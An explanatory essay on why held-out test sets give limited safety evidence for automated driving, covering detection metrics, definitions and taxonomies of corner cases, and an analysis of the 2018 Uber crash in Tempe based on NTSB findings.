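# Corner cases and the limits of test-set coverage in automated driving

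## What is a held-out test set supposed to show about safety?

An automated driving system is hardware and software that does the whole driving task, without human supervision, in the conditions its developers designed it for. Robotaxis use such systems. Driver assistance, such as the lane keeping in many private cars, doesn't count because a human has to supervise it. Much of the software in both is machine-learned. For example, engineers train a model to recognise pedestrians from many labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like.

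Developers cannot confirm by inspecting a trained model that it will recognise every pedestrian. They instead measure its performance on a held-out test set, which is labelled data kept out of training, and use the score to estimate how the model will perform on new inputs. The score then serves as evidence that the vehicle is safe. A corner case (or "edge case") is an input or situation that is rare or missing in the data and that the system may handle badly. A finite test set contains few or no corner cases, so the score provides only limited evidence of how the system will handle them.

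### How the vehicle drives

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the usual autonomous-vehicle software as a loop. The vehicle senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and locates itself on a map. Perception software then detects and classifies objects, lanes, free road space and traffic lights. Prediction software estimates what other road users intend and where they will move. A planner generates possible trajectories, and a controller turns the selected one into steering, braking and acceleration. Some designs add a second channel that checks the first and can reject its output or switch to a fallback.

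Errors early in the loop affect later steps. If the perception software misses a person, the prediction software can't forecast that person's movement, and the planner may treat the spot as empty road. Newer "end-to-end" models merge these tasks into a single network that maps sensor data to a planned trajectory. Perception remains the easiest part to test on held-out data, because a human annotator can mark the right answer on an image.

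### Splitting the data and scoring the model

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training set, use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings, and leave the test set alone until the end. They keep the sets separate because a model can do well on its training images by fitting their particulars, which may not help it with new ones. BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 annotated driving images, has 70,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. The organisers of KITTI, an older, widely used dataset, do not publish the labels of its official test images, so researchers often split the 7,481 labelled images themselves. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) used an 80/20 split, which left 1,497 images with 896 labelled pedestrians in the smaller part.

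To score a detector, an evaluator compares its output with the labels. A labelled object that the detector finds is a true positive (TP), a labelled object that it misses is a false negative (FN), and a detection with no labelled object behind it is a false positive (FP). Two ratios follow:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector finds;
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its detections that are real.

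Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give the example of a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 2,334 / 2,440, or 95.66%. Detectors attach a confidence value to each detection, and developers choose the threshold above which a detection counts. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, and a perfect detector scores 1. False positives can cause needless hard braking, but a false negative is the dangerous error when a pedestrian is in the road.

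### From a score to a safety claim

A recall figure means little for safety until developers state where the vehicle will drive. The operational design domain, a term from the engineering standard SAE J3016, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they designed it to drive. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) notes that the limits can concern the environment, the location or the time of day. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, developers have to show that the vehicle drives safely inside this domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A domain narrows what the tests have to represent, but it cannot list everything the vehicle may encounter. For example, a domain that includes dry city streets at night, as many do, also includes anyone who might be crossing them.

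Exposure is how often a vehicle or fleet meets a given situation, per mile or per hour. ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in vehicle electronics, rates hazardous events by exposure, severity of harm and controllability, which is how well the people involved could still avoid the harm. Developers can also use exposure to calculate an overall failure rate. They divide the domain into situations, multiply the failure rate in each situation by that situation's share of encounters, and add the results. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) bases its assessment method on this sum, using situations such as "foggy, at dawn or dusk".

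An assurance argument is a structured case that links evidence, through stated assumptions, to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. In the cone example, the recall of 95.66% supports a claim about the model's performance, which in turn supports the claim that the cone detector is safe. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add uncertainty to the figure because the developers may not know how good the dataset is.

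Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a required test score from a safety target. The example is a camera system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, but the same reasoning applies to a car. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 consecutive images, so it fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network has a 0.1 probability of missing the sign in each image, and the misses are independent, the chance of 7 or more misses is about 1 in 20,000 by the binomial formula, well within the target. Pai therefore requires a recall of at least 0.9 in testing, measured on at least 26,393 independent samples from a representative distribution.

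The inference from a test score to road safety, in this example and in general, needs five premises:

1. The test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on the road, so that each kind of situation is about as common in one as in the other.
2. The test inputs are independent of the training data and of one another.
3. The labels are right.
4. The score measures what matters for harm.
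5. The sample is large enough for the rarest hazard that matters.

If all five hold, the failure rate in the test is a fair estimate of the failure rate on the road, and developers can use it to support higher-level claims in the assurance argument. In practice, any of the five can fail.

### Where the premises fail

A held-out test set is only as representative as the data it was drawn from. If a developer collects images only on sunny days and sets a fifth of them aside for testing, neither the training set nor the test set will contain rain. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A test set from the same drives would not have revealed the problem. Test data can also become unrepresentative when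 conditions change after testing, but the concern here is with cases that are rare or absent even when conditions stay the same.

Consecutive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so careful developers keep each drive entirely within either the training set or the test set. Separate drives can still pass the same place, however, so the test set may not be independent of the training data. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, the standard benchmark for end-to-end driving, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split with almost no geographic overlap, trained models on each version, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that neither version had used for training. The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, on a 100-point scale, when they had not trained on the test locations. A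 baseline without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. The model with the largest loss scored 6.9 points lower where an original training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points lower elsewhere. The share of scenes in which that model scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

Löwens and colleagues had earlier found some contrary evidence. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data, one of these models showed no drop, and they judged memorised locations an unlikely explanation for driving performance. However, their benchmark partly used artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the exercise on recorded scenes with two other models, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. For a robotaxi that only drives the same mapped streets, some overlap between training and test locations is realistic, and the inflated score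 may be the relevant one, but it is poor evidence of how the robotaxi would drive on a street the developer has never recorded.

Test inputs can also depend on one another. In the runway example, the 12 images show the same sign a moment apart, and a network that misses the sign in one image is likely to miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the network sees a sign in either all 12 images or none, and a recall of 0.9 means that it misses 1 sign in 10 instead of 1 in 20,000. Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence serves only to set the requirement and that developers must verify the finished component on realistic, correlated data. Salako and Muhammad likewise call independence "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by driving software. In the scenario they computed, assuming independence gave the most optimistic result, because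 an unreliable system can run for a long time without failure while conditions stay easy.

The people who label test sets miss some objects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators recheck four well-known datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. The number of labelled objects rose by 5.1% in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and by 60% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes regions that the original annotators had deliberately marked as "don't care". Counting only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the annotators largely agreed, the missing ones come to 2.4% of the original total. Most of the rest are small, partly hidden or crowded together, but a small figure in an image may be a distant pedestrian whom the vehicle is about to reach. If a detector misses an unlabelled object, the miss does not count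 as a false negative. After relabelling, the ranking of models stayed largely the same, but their scores changed. This should reassure a researcher choosing between two detectors much more than a developer who has to show that recall exceeds a fixed number.

Recall gives every missed detection the same weight, however much harm it could cause, so missing a pedestrian behind a fence on the far side of the road counts as much as missing one stepping into the lane. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safety case often has to link a component's error rate to hazard rates, exposure and severity, and that their own worked examples do not yet do so. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) had already described a "fragmented landscape of metrics" in which it was unclear whether the available methods could ever together achieve an acceptable level of safety.

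### How an average conceals a failing group

Corner cases most directly strain the requirement on sample size. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 pedestrians, 5 of whom are pushing bicycles. A detector that finds 9,500 of the pedestrians, including those 5, has a recall of 95.00%. A second detector that finds the same people except the 5 with bicycles has a recall of 9,495 / 10,000, or 94.95%. Its overall recall is only 0.05 percentage points lower, although its recall for people pushing bicycles is zero instead of 100%.

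The difference between the two scores is too small to notice. With 10,000 independent pedestrians and a recall near 95%, the standard error, or how much the score varies by chance between samples, is about 0.22 percentage points, more than four times the difference. A stricter pass mark would not help much either, because a developer could make up for missing those 5 people by detecting 5 more ordinary pedestrians. The example has a real counterpart in Tempe, Arizona, where in 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

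Real data shows the same pattern. Herd, Kelly and Trapp trained a current object detector on BDD100K and tested it on the 10,000 validation images. Over all conditions, it found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a recall of 65.3%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22 people, but leaving those 22 out of the count would raise the overall recall by only 0.04 percentage points. The images also contained just one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, so the measured recall for that situation is 0%. Working out how many cases a developer would need for a meaningful figure requires the statistics of rare failures.

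A developer can break the score down by group if the labels record the group. BDD100K has a weather label for each image, so Herd, Kelly and Trapp could separate out the foggy images. People pushing bicycles are harder to isolate. The open dataset of the robotaxi company Waymo has box labels for four classes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Under Waymo's labelling rules, which *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces, a person riding a bicycle is a cyclist, while a person pushing one is a pedestrian whose box leaves out the bicycle. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset of cyclists, e-scooter riders and pedestrians, instead labels the person and the bicycle as separate objects. To count the people pushing bicycles in Waymo's dataset, or compute recall for them, a developer would have to go back through the images to find them.

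## What makes an input a corner case?

Researchers have not settled on a definition of "edge case", as Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues found in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024). Some reserve the term for a single condition at an extreme, such as very low visibility, and use "corner case" for ordinary conditions that become difficult in combination, such as moderate rain on a bend in dense traffic. Many use the two interchangeably. A more serious ambiguity is that either term can refer to four different properties:

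- the situation is rare in the world;
- the data contains few or no examples of it;
- the model often gets it wrong;
- a mistake in it would be dangerous.

A mattress lying in a motorway lane may have all four, but each can also occur without the others.

### Four separate properties

Situations that are rare in the world can be common in a dataset if developers look for them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of unusual driving situations. In a sample of 6.4 million miles of driving logs, automatic filters selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. Debris, such as furniture on the road, is among the dataset's three largest categories, so a model trained on the dataset would have many examples of something drivers seldom meet. The model may also recognise an armchair on the verge easily, and a mistake about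 it would do no harm.

Conversely, everyday things can be missing from the data. Koopman notes that data collected in summer lacks heavy parkas and data collected in winter lacks leaves on trees. A detector that has never processed an image of a parka might miss the person wearing it, with serious results. A leafy tree beside the road is probably easy to handle and harmless to mistake for a hedge, so the only reason to call it a corner case is that the data lacks it. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) counts night driving as part of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare, because about 88% of the scenes in the standard dataset nuScenes take place by day. In evaluations that *VLMine* (2024) discusses, pedestrians shorter than 1.4 metres count as long-tail objects, although many of them are children.

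Some objects are hard to detect however much data a developer collects. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi et al., 2022) distinguishes rare objects, which a model gets wrong because it had too few examples, from hard objects, which give the sensors too little information. A distant car mostly hidden behind another is hard because it returns only a few lidar points. Such cars are common on the road and in the data, and missing one parked in a side street has no consequences.

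A situation can also be dangerous without being rare. Overtaking a cyclist is routine, and the cyclist is usually in plain view, but a mistake can be fatal. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) therefore treats typical, critical and edge-case scenarios as overlapping classes.

Some datasets merge these properties into one score. Xu and colleagues compared the "rarity" of several datasets by having a language model rate each scene from 0 to 100, but their prompt based the rating on complexity and risk as well as how unusual the scene was. The prompt for *nuReasoning* (2026), another long-tail dataset, has separate fields for safety and rarity but still produces a single score from 1 to 10. An unusual object that does not affect how the vehicle should drive gets only 3 or 4.

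### Taxonomies by level

The best-known taxonomy sorts corner cases by where in the input the unusual feature lies. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues proposed five levels for cameras in 2020: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. They illustrated these levels in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021), ordering them by how complex each kind of case is, in theory, to detect.

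Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*, extended the taxonomy to lidar and radar. They replaced the pixel level with a sensor layer, which has a hardware level and a physical level, and grouped the remaining levels into a content layer and a temporal layer. Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022), in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, reproduce the scheme with examples for each sensor. Typical cases are:

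| Layer | Level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Hardware | dead pixels in a camera; a broken mirror in a lidar |
| Sensor | Physical | glare from a low sun; black cars that disappear from a lidar scan |
| Content | Domain | heavy snow; a first drive in a country with traffic on the left |
| Content | Object | a bear; lost cargo on the road; a person on crutches or in costume; a dust cloud in a lidar scan |
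| Content | Scene | a fallen tree across the road; a demonstration; people pictured on a billboard |
| Temporal | Scenario | a person who steps out from behind a parked trailer |

Heidecker and colleagues also include a method layer for cases in which a model reaches its limits. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a failure caused by incomplete training data.

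The levels help engineers plan recordings and choose detection methods, and newer benchmarks such as *ExceptionDrive* (2026) still draw on them. However, the levels do not match the four properties. Breitenstein and colleagues divide the scenario level by familiarity and danger. Overtaking a cyclist is "risky" (known but potentially dangerous), joining a motorway may be "novel" (unknown but not especially dangerous), and the person behind the trailer is "anomalous" (unknown and dangerous). The object level has no such division, so a bear in the road and a person on crutches at a traffic light are the same kind of case.

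The examples also reflect what people find unusual more than what a particular dataset contains. Breitenstein and colleagues count a rush-hour traffic jam as a corner case because it is an unusual quantity of familiar objects. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object that some automated systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams, so a jam is the normal case for them.

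### Defining corner cases by the data

Schmidt and colleagues propose a definition that refers only to the data. Let *D* be the examples that developers have collected, and let *P*<sub>D</sub> be their empirical distribution, which is high where examples are dense and low where they are sparse. A new input *x* with correct label *y* is a corner case if and only if

*P*<sub>D</sub>(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0.

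Corner cases can be divided into two main types. A semantic corner case is an otherwise familiar image that contains an unfamiliar object. A covariate corner case is an image that looks different as a whole but contains familiar objects. The street scenes in Cityscapes include no aeroplanes and no bad weather. For a model trained on them, an aeroplane on the road would therefore be a semantic corner case, and fog would be a covariate one.

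The condition "≈ 0" needs interpretation, because almost every image is unique when compared pixel by pixel. Schmidt and colleagues therefore estimate density from features that a neural network computes for each image. One of their measures is the distance from a new image to its 50th-nearest neighbour among the training images. Whether an input is a corner case depends partly on the network and on the developer's cut-off.

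An input in a low-density region need not be extreme. In Koopman's example, a model has data from dry and wet roads, and a road that is damp after rain lies between the two. The model might treat the damp road as dry or as wet, although it may require a different response from either.

A condition that is absent from the training data also doesn't necessarily cause failure. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Cityscapes images and tested a model trained without fog. On a 100-point measure of how well it outlined objects, the model scored 75.8 in the lightest fog and 68.5 in the thickest. Their density estimate clearly separated the thickest fog from clear weather, but often failed to separate the lightest fog from clear weather. They conclude that light fog is not really a low-density input, which would make the definition consistent with the model's performance. The test used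 only three levels of fog, so it is weak evidence that density tracks difficulty in general.

### Familiar objects in a new combination

Rahmani and colleagues quote an earlier definition by Koopman, in which an edge case is a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. In 2026, Koopman instead defined an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, whether or not people consider it rare. Tech Brew reports that the trouble Waymo's vehicles have had around school buses does not count as an edge case because school buses are relatively common. Under Koopman's 2026 definition, whether it counts depends on what Waymo's training data contains.

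His definition also includes new combinations of familiar things. Suppose a vehicle approaches a stop sign and a person has a hand on the sign's pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the vehicle should stop, wait for the person to cross if they intend to, and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a movable pole, the vehicle should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any reasonable dataset includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they are connected.

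High-visibility clothing or visible roadworks can help a vehicle tell the two situations apart, but the roadworks may be around a corner. A detailed map might show whether a permanent sign stands there, if it is up to date. The case is plausible, since *Dash2Sim* (2026) lists workers with stop and slow paddles among the behaviours in its test work zones.

The example fits the definition by density poorly. The image contains no new kind of object and its overall appearance is ordinary, so it is neither a semantic nor a covariate corner case. It could still satisfy the general condition if there are almost no examples of this combination. But a detector could label the person, the pole and the sign correctly in both situations, and the vehicle could still drive on when it should wait. To find that error, developers have to test the vehicle's action as well as the detector's labels.

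### Is every mistake an edge case?

Koopman goes further and argues that, unless its equipment is defective, a vehicle that makes a mistake "has by definition encountered an edge case", because it was under-trained on something. Taken literally, this definition makes the term uninformative. If every such mistake proves that the training was insufficient, no evidence could count against the claim, and calling a failure an edge case does not explain it. A company could also truthfully say that its vehicles handle everything except edge cases, however often they crashed.

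Some researchers define corner cases more explicitly by error. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, adopts a definition that covers any input that causes unexpected or incorrect behaviour. *Corner case data description and detection* (2021) also includes inputs that the model classifies correctly but would get wrong after a tiny change. These definitions suit engineers searching for faults, but engineers must run the model on an input to tell whether it is a corner case.

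If Koopman instead means that every mistake comes from a shortage of examples, there are counterexamples. A car hidden behind another remains hard to detect with any amount of data. A programmer can make an error in a planner's conventional code. Labels can also be wrong, as they are for many objects in KITTI. A model might learn to ignore distant pedestrians if annotators left them unlabelled in thousands of training images. Koopman could answer that better training would teach a vehicle to slow down where its view is blocked, and that mislabelled examples do not count as proper training. But if "under-trained" covers everything that anyone could have done better, the claim is empty again.

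Koopman cites a March 2026 report that a school district tried and failed to help Waymo train its vehicles to stop for school buses. He suspects that bad behaviour is hard to correct in end-to-end models, and believes that objections to this claim are really about whether training can be improved. But if more examples do not fix a mistake, a lack of examples may not have caused it, or the new examples may have lacked the relevant feature.

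The best reply is to measure scarcity in the data independently of the model's mistakes, which turns the definition into a hypothesis that could be false. Jiang and colleagues did this with Waymo's data. They trained a detector on a small labelled set, extracted its internal features for each object, and fitted a second model to estimate how common those features were. Detectors had lower recall on the objects that the second model rated as rare. The researchers then had people label the rarest objects in a larger unlabelled pool, which required only about 3% of the remaining data. After retraining, performance on rare kinds of object was 31% better than with a standard method that relied on automatic labels. In a variant of the method, they left out objects that had few lidar points or were more than 50 metres away, because more examples of them would not help. Their results support a modest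 version of Koopman's claim, that under-representation is a common and often correctable cause of error.

An investigator can similarly make the claim that a robotaxi "met an edge case" specific by identifying the triggering condition and the functional gap. Hodge and colleagues use these two terms from ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without an equipment fault. A triggering condition is a specific set of circumstances that leads to a failure, and a functional gap is the resulting shortfall in performance. For example, the investigator could write that the robotaxi drove past a worker's stop sign because it treated the sign as fixed, and engineers could test whether that is true.

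Koopman also wants to stop companies from using "edge case" as an excuse for embarrassing incidents. Under his definition, a company can't dismiss an unusual situation as bad luck, because it chooses its own training data. The definition is useful as a rule for who must respond to a mistake, even when a shortage of data didn't cause it.

### How the definition changes a coverage claim

Coverage is the share of relevant conditions that a test set represents, and the definition of a corner case determines which conditions are relevant. A test set could represent 99.97% of miles driven and still omit every situation of the kind that Waymo selected for its dataset. Six recordings, one for each row of the table, would cover 100% of the levels in the taxonomy.

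If corner cases are defined as inputs from low-density regions of the training data, an ordinary held-out test set contains almost none, because it comes from the same collected data as the training set. Developers who want to test corner cases must collect them separately. Once they add these inputs to the training data, the inputs are no longer corner cases, so any coverage figure applies only to one version of the dataset.

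If corner cases are the inputs a model gets wrong, they change whenever engineers retrain the model. A test set built from past failures can show whether the engineers have fixed those failures, but not how many others remain. If corner cases are instead the situations in which a mistake would be dangerous, they include ordinary manoeuvres such as overtaking a cyclist.

A test set can include every attribute value and still miss most combinations of values. Suppose a developer describes each scene by 10 attributes, such as weather and road type, and each attribute has 4 possible values. There are 40 single values, 720 pairs of values from different attributes, and 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, full combinations. A test set of 10,000 scenes could include every value and every pair, but it would include less than 1% of the full combinations. It could contain thousands of pedestrians, bicycles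 and dark roads without one person pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

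## Was the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe a failure of test coverage?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental automated driving system. The system was driving, and one employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The crash was the first in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and writers often cite it as an example of software failing on an unexpected input.

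The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but that its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's test drivers met such people routinely, and there is no evidence that the data lacked examples of them.

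### How the system tracked Herzberg

The system detected objects with radar, lidar and cameras, and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted where the object would go from a goal typical of that label and the object's earlier positions, or tracking history. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane.

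When the system changed an object's label, it treated the object as new and ignored its earlier positions. The system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it assumed they would stay where they were, and it counted them as obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from their observed movement, and only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

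Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, and the car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. The NTSB reconstructed the system's labels and predictions from its recorded data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between staying still and moving along the left lane |
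| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision path |

Each time the system relabeled the pedestrian, it discarded the history that showed she was moving across the road. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the system wrongly assumed she was heading along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. As a result, until 1.5 seconds before impact, every predicted path kept her out of the car's way, although a straight line through her earlier positions would have crossed its lane.

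The investigators give two explanations for why the system never labelled the victim a pedestrian. In one passage, they say it was because there was no crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. Later they write that the system could identify pedestrians, and they attribute the error to the general difficulty of identifying objects. If the first explanation is right, a design choice caused both the wrong labels and the wrong predictions. If the second is right, the perception software failed to recognize her from her appearance, perhaps because of the bicycle, and better training data might have helped.

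### Why the car did not brake

When Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, the system planned a path around her to the right. Within 0.3 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration at more than 5 m/s³ (a limit on how abruptly the brakes come on).

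In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The operator received no alert when the delay began. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs involve a similar trade-off.

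The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. By then the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to soften an impact. Instead, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car had already slowed a little for a planned right turn, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

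Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. The system calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that braking within its limits would not be enough. At 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the car had left. Immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed, but the system had used up the time needed to avoid the collision during the preceding seconds of wrong predictions.

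The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in an experimental system that is prone to false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard just to make an impact less severe. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce an impact and raised the limit on jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) to 20 m/s³. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

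### Was a pedestrian crossing there a rare input?

The first explanations concerned visibility. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), a study from two months after the crash, said it was "still unknown" why Uber's system had been unable to detect Herzberg, and ran object-recognition software on the dashboard video. She becomes visible in that video only about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much better there than in the video, and Uber's radar and lidar had detected her long before she became visible in it.

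*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) attributed the changing labels to "unexpected inputs", but noted that Uber had not programmed the system to classify a jaywalker. Whether the input was unexpected depends on whose expectations are meant. The operator and several colleagues told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the system was driving. Uber trained its operators for such encounters with motorised dummies on a closed course. Its cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles.

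The investigators did not count the encounters and described them as occasional rather than routine. But even if a jaywalker appeared on only one run in a thousand, the fleet would have met 50 on this route alone. The site also had features that suggested pedestrians might cross there, including a brick pattern on the central reservation that looked like a footpath and four signs telling pedestrians not to cross. Uber put no lighting restrictions on its tests, so darkness was within the operational design domain. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, added that nearly 75% of US pedestrian deaths occur in the dark and more than 70% occur between intersections.

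A useful description of the crash identifies its triggering condition, which was a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's design assigned no crossing goal to any such pedestrian, with or without a bicycle. A defender of the rare-input reading could add that Herzberg wore a dark coat and that her bicycle had no side reflectors. Few of the 50,000 runs can have included someone pushing such a bicycle across that road at night, but almost any event becomes rare if it is described in enough detail.

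The narrower description may still explain why the gap had not caused an earlier death. If the system consistently labelled most jaywalkers as pedestrians, it could have predicted their paths from their movement alone. The bicycle might then have been part of the triggering condition because it made the label unstable. Alternatively, operators may have braked for earlier jaywalkers, or the jaywalkers may have waited for the car to pass. The investigators do not say which happened. Uber's record could easily have seemed reassuring, because none of the 37 other crashes and incidents it recorded in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018 involved a test vehicle hitting a pedestrian.

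### Where the case was missing

A developer's test cars can encounter jaywalkers every week and still handle them badly. The recordings may never reach the dataset, or the labels may not identify these people as jaywalkers. The tests may include jaywalkers but let a car pass even when it predicts their movements wrongly. Or the developer may never have required the car to anticipate them. Each gap needs a different remedy, and the evidence from Tempe is much stronger for some gaps than for others.

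Uber's fleet had probably recorded jaywalkers before the crash, since the cars' cameras filmed continuously, staff regularly reviewed parts of the recordings, and operators could tag unusual events on a tablet. But the investigators do not describe what Uber put into its training or test sets, which may have included hundreds of people pushing bicycles or none.

It is equally unclear how annotators labelled the training images. Inconsistent labelling of people pushing bicycles might produce a detector that switches between classifications, but nothing in the investigation shows that Uber's training images were labelled inconsistently. The sequence of classifications the car produced is not evidence of how annotators labelled those images.

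According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's internal audit after the crash recommended more formal track tests and a consistent requirement that software pass these and offline tests before going on the road. This suggests that Uber had not always required software to pass such tests, but it doesn't show whether a test with a jaywalker existed or whether the software would have failed it.

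Some tests would have missed the fault even if they had included Herzberg's crossing. If a test scored only whether the system detected an object, she would have counted as detected from 5.6 seconds before impact. A test on single images could have revealed the wrong labels, but not the loss of tracking history, which happens only over a sequence. Developers could have exposed both problems by comparing predicted paths with the paths people took. They would still have needed to report errors for people away from crosswalks separately, because an average over all road users could have hidden them.

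The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives direct evidence of a gap in the design requirements. It states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report concludes that Uber did not adequately manage a risk it should have anticipated. Consistent with these findings, Uber later changed the system to predict that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed.

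More data would have only partly closed this gap. Schmidt and colleagues suggest resolving corner cases by adding suitable samples to the training data. More images of people pushing bicycles might have kept Herzberg's label stable, and the system could then have predicted her path from her movement. But they would not have given her a goal or changed the rule that erased her history when her label changed, so another object with an unstable label could have caused the same failure.

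*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, cites Tempe and other crashes to argue for out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, and a cautious fallback. Uber's system already had a label for unknown objects and repeatedly applied it to Herzberg. It lacked the cautious response because it assumed that unknown objects would stay still. Slowing down for an object whose label kept changing would have been a sensible precaution that required no separate detector.

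### The operator and the other safeguards

A missing requirement was not necessarily the only cause. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. She was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

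Contributing causes included inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it usually works). The investigators traced all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had no dedicated safety manager for its road tests and no formal safety plan. It seldom checked the cabin videos, and in late 2017 it had cut each car's crew from two people to one. The investigators also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing causes.

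Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) use the crash as an example in *What's my role?*, their study of responsibility for AI systems. They warn that a human operator can become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame for outputs that others were responsible for. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, also looked beyond the operator, describing the collision as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking).

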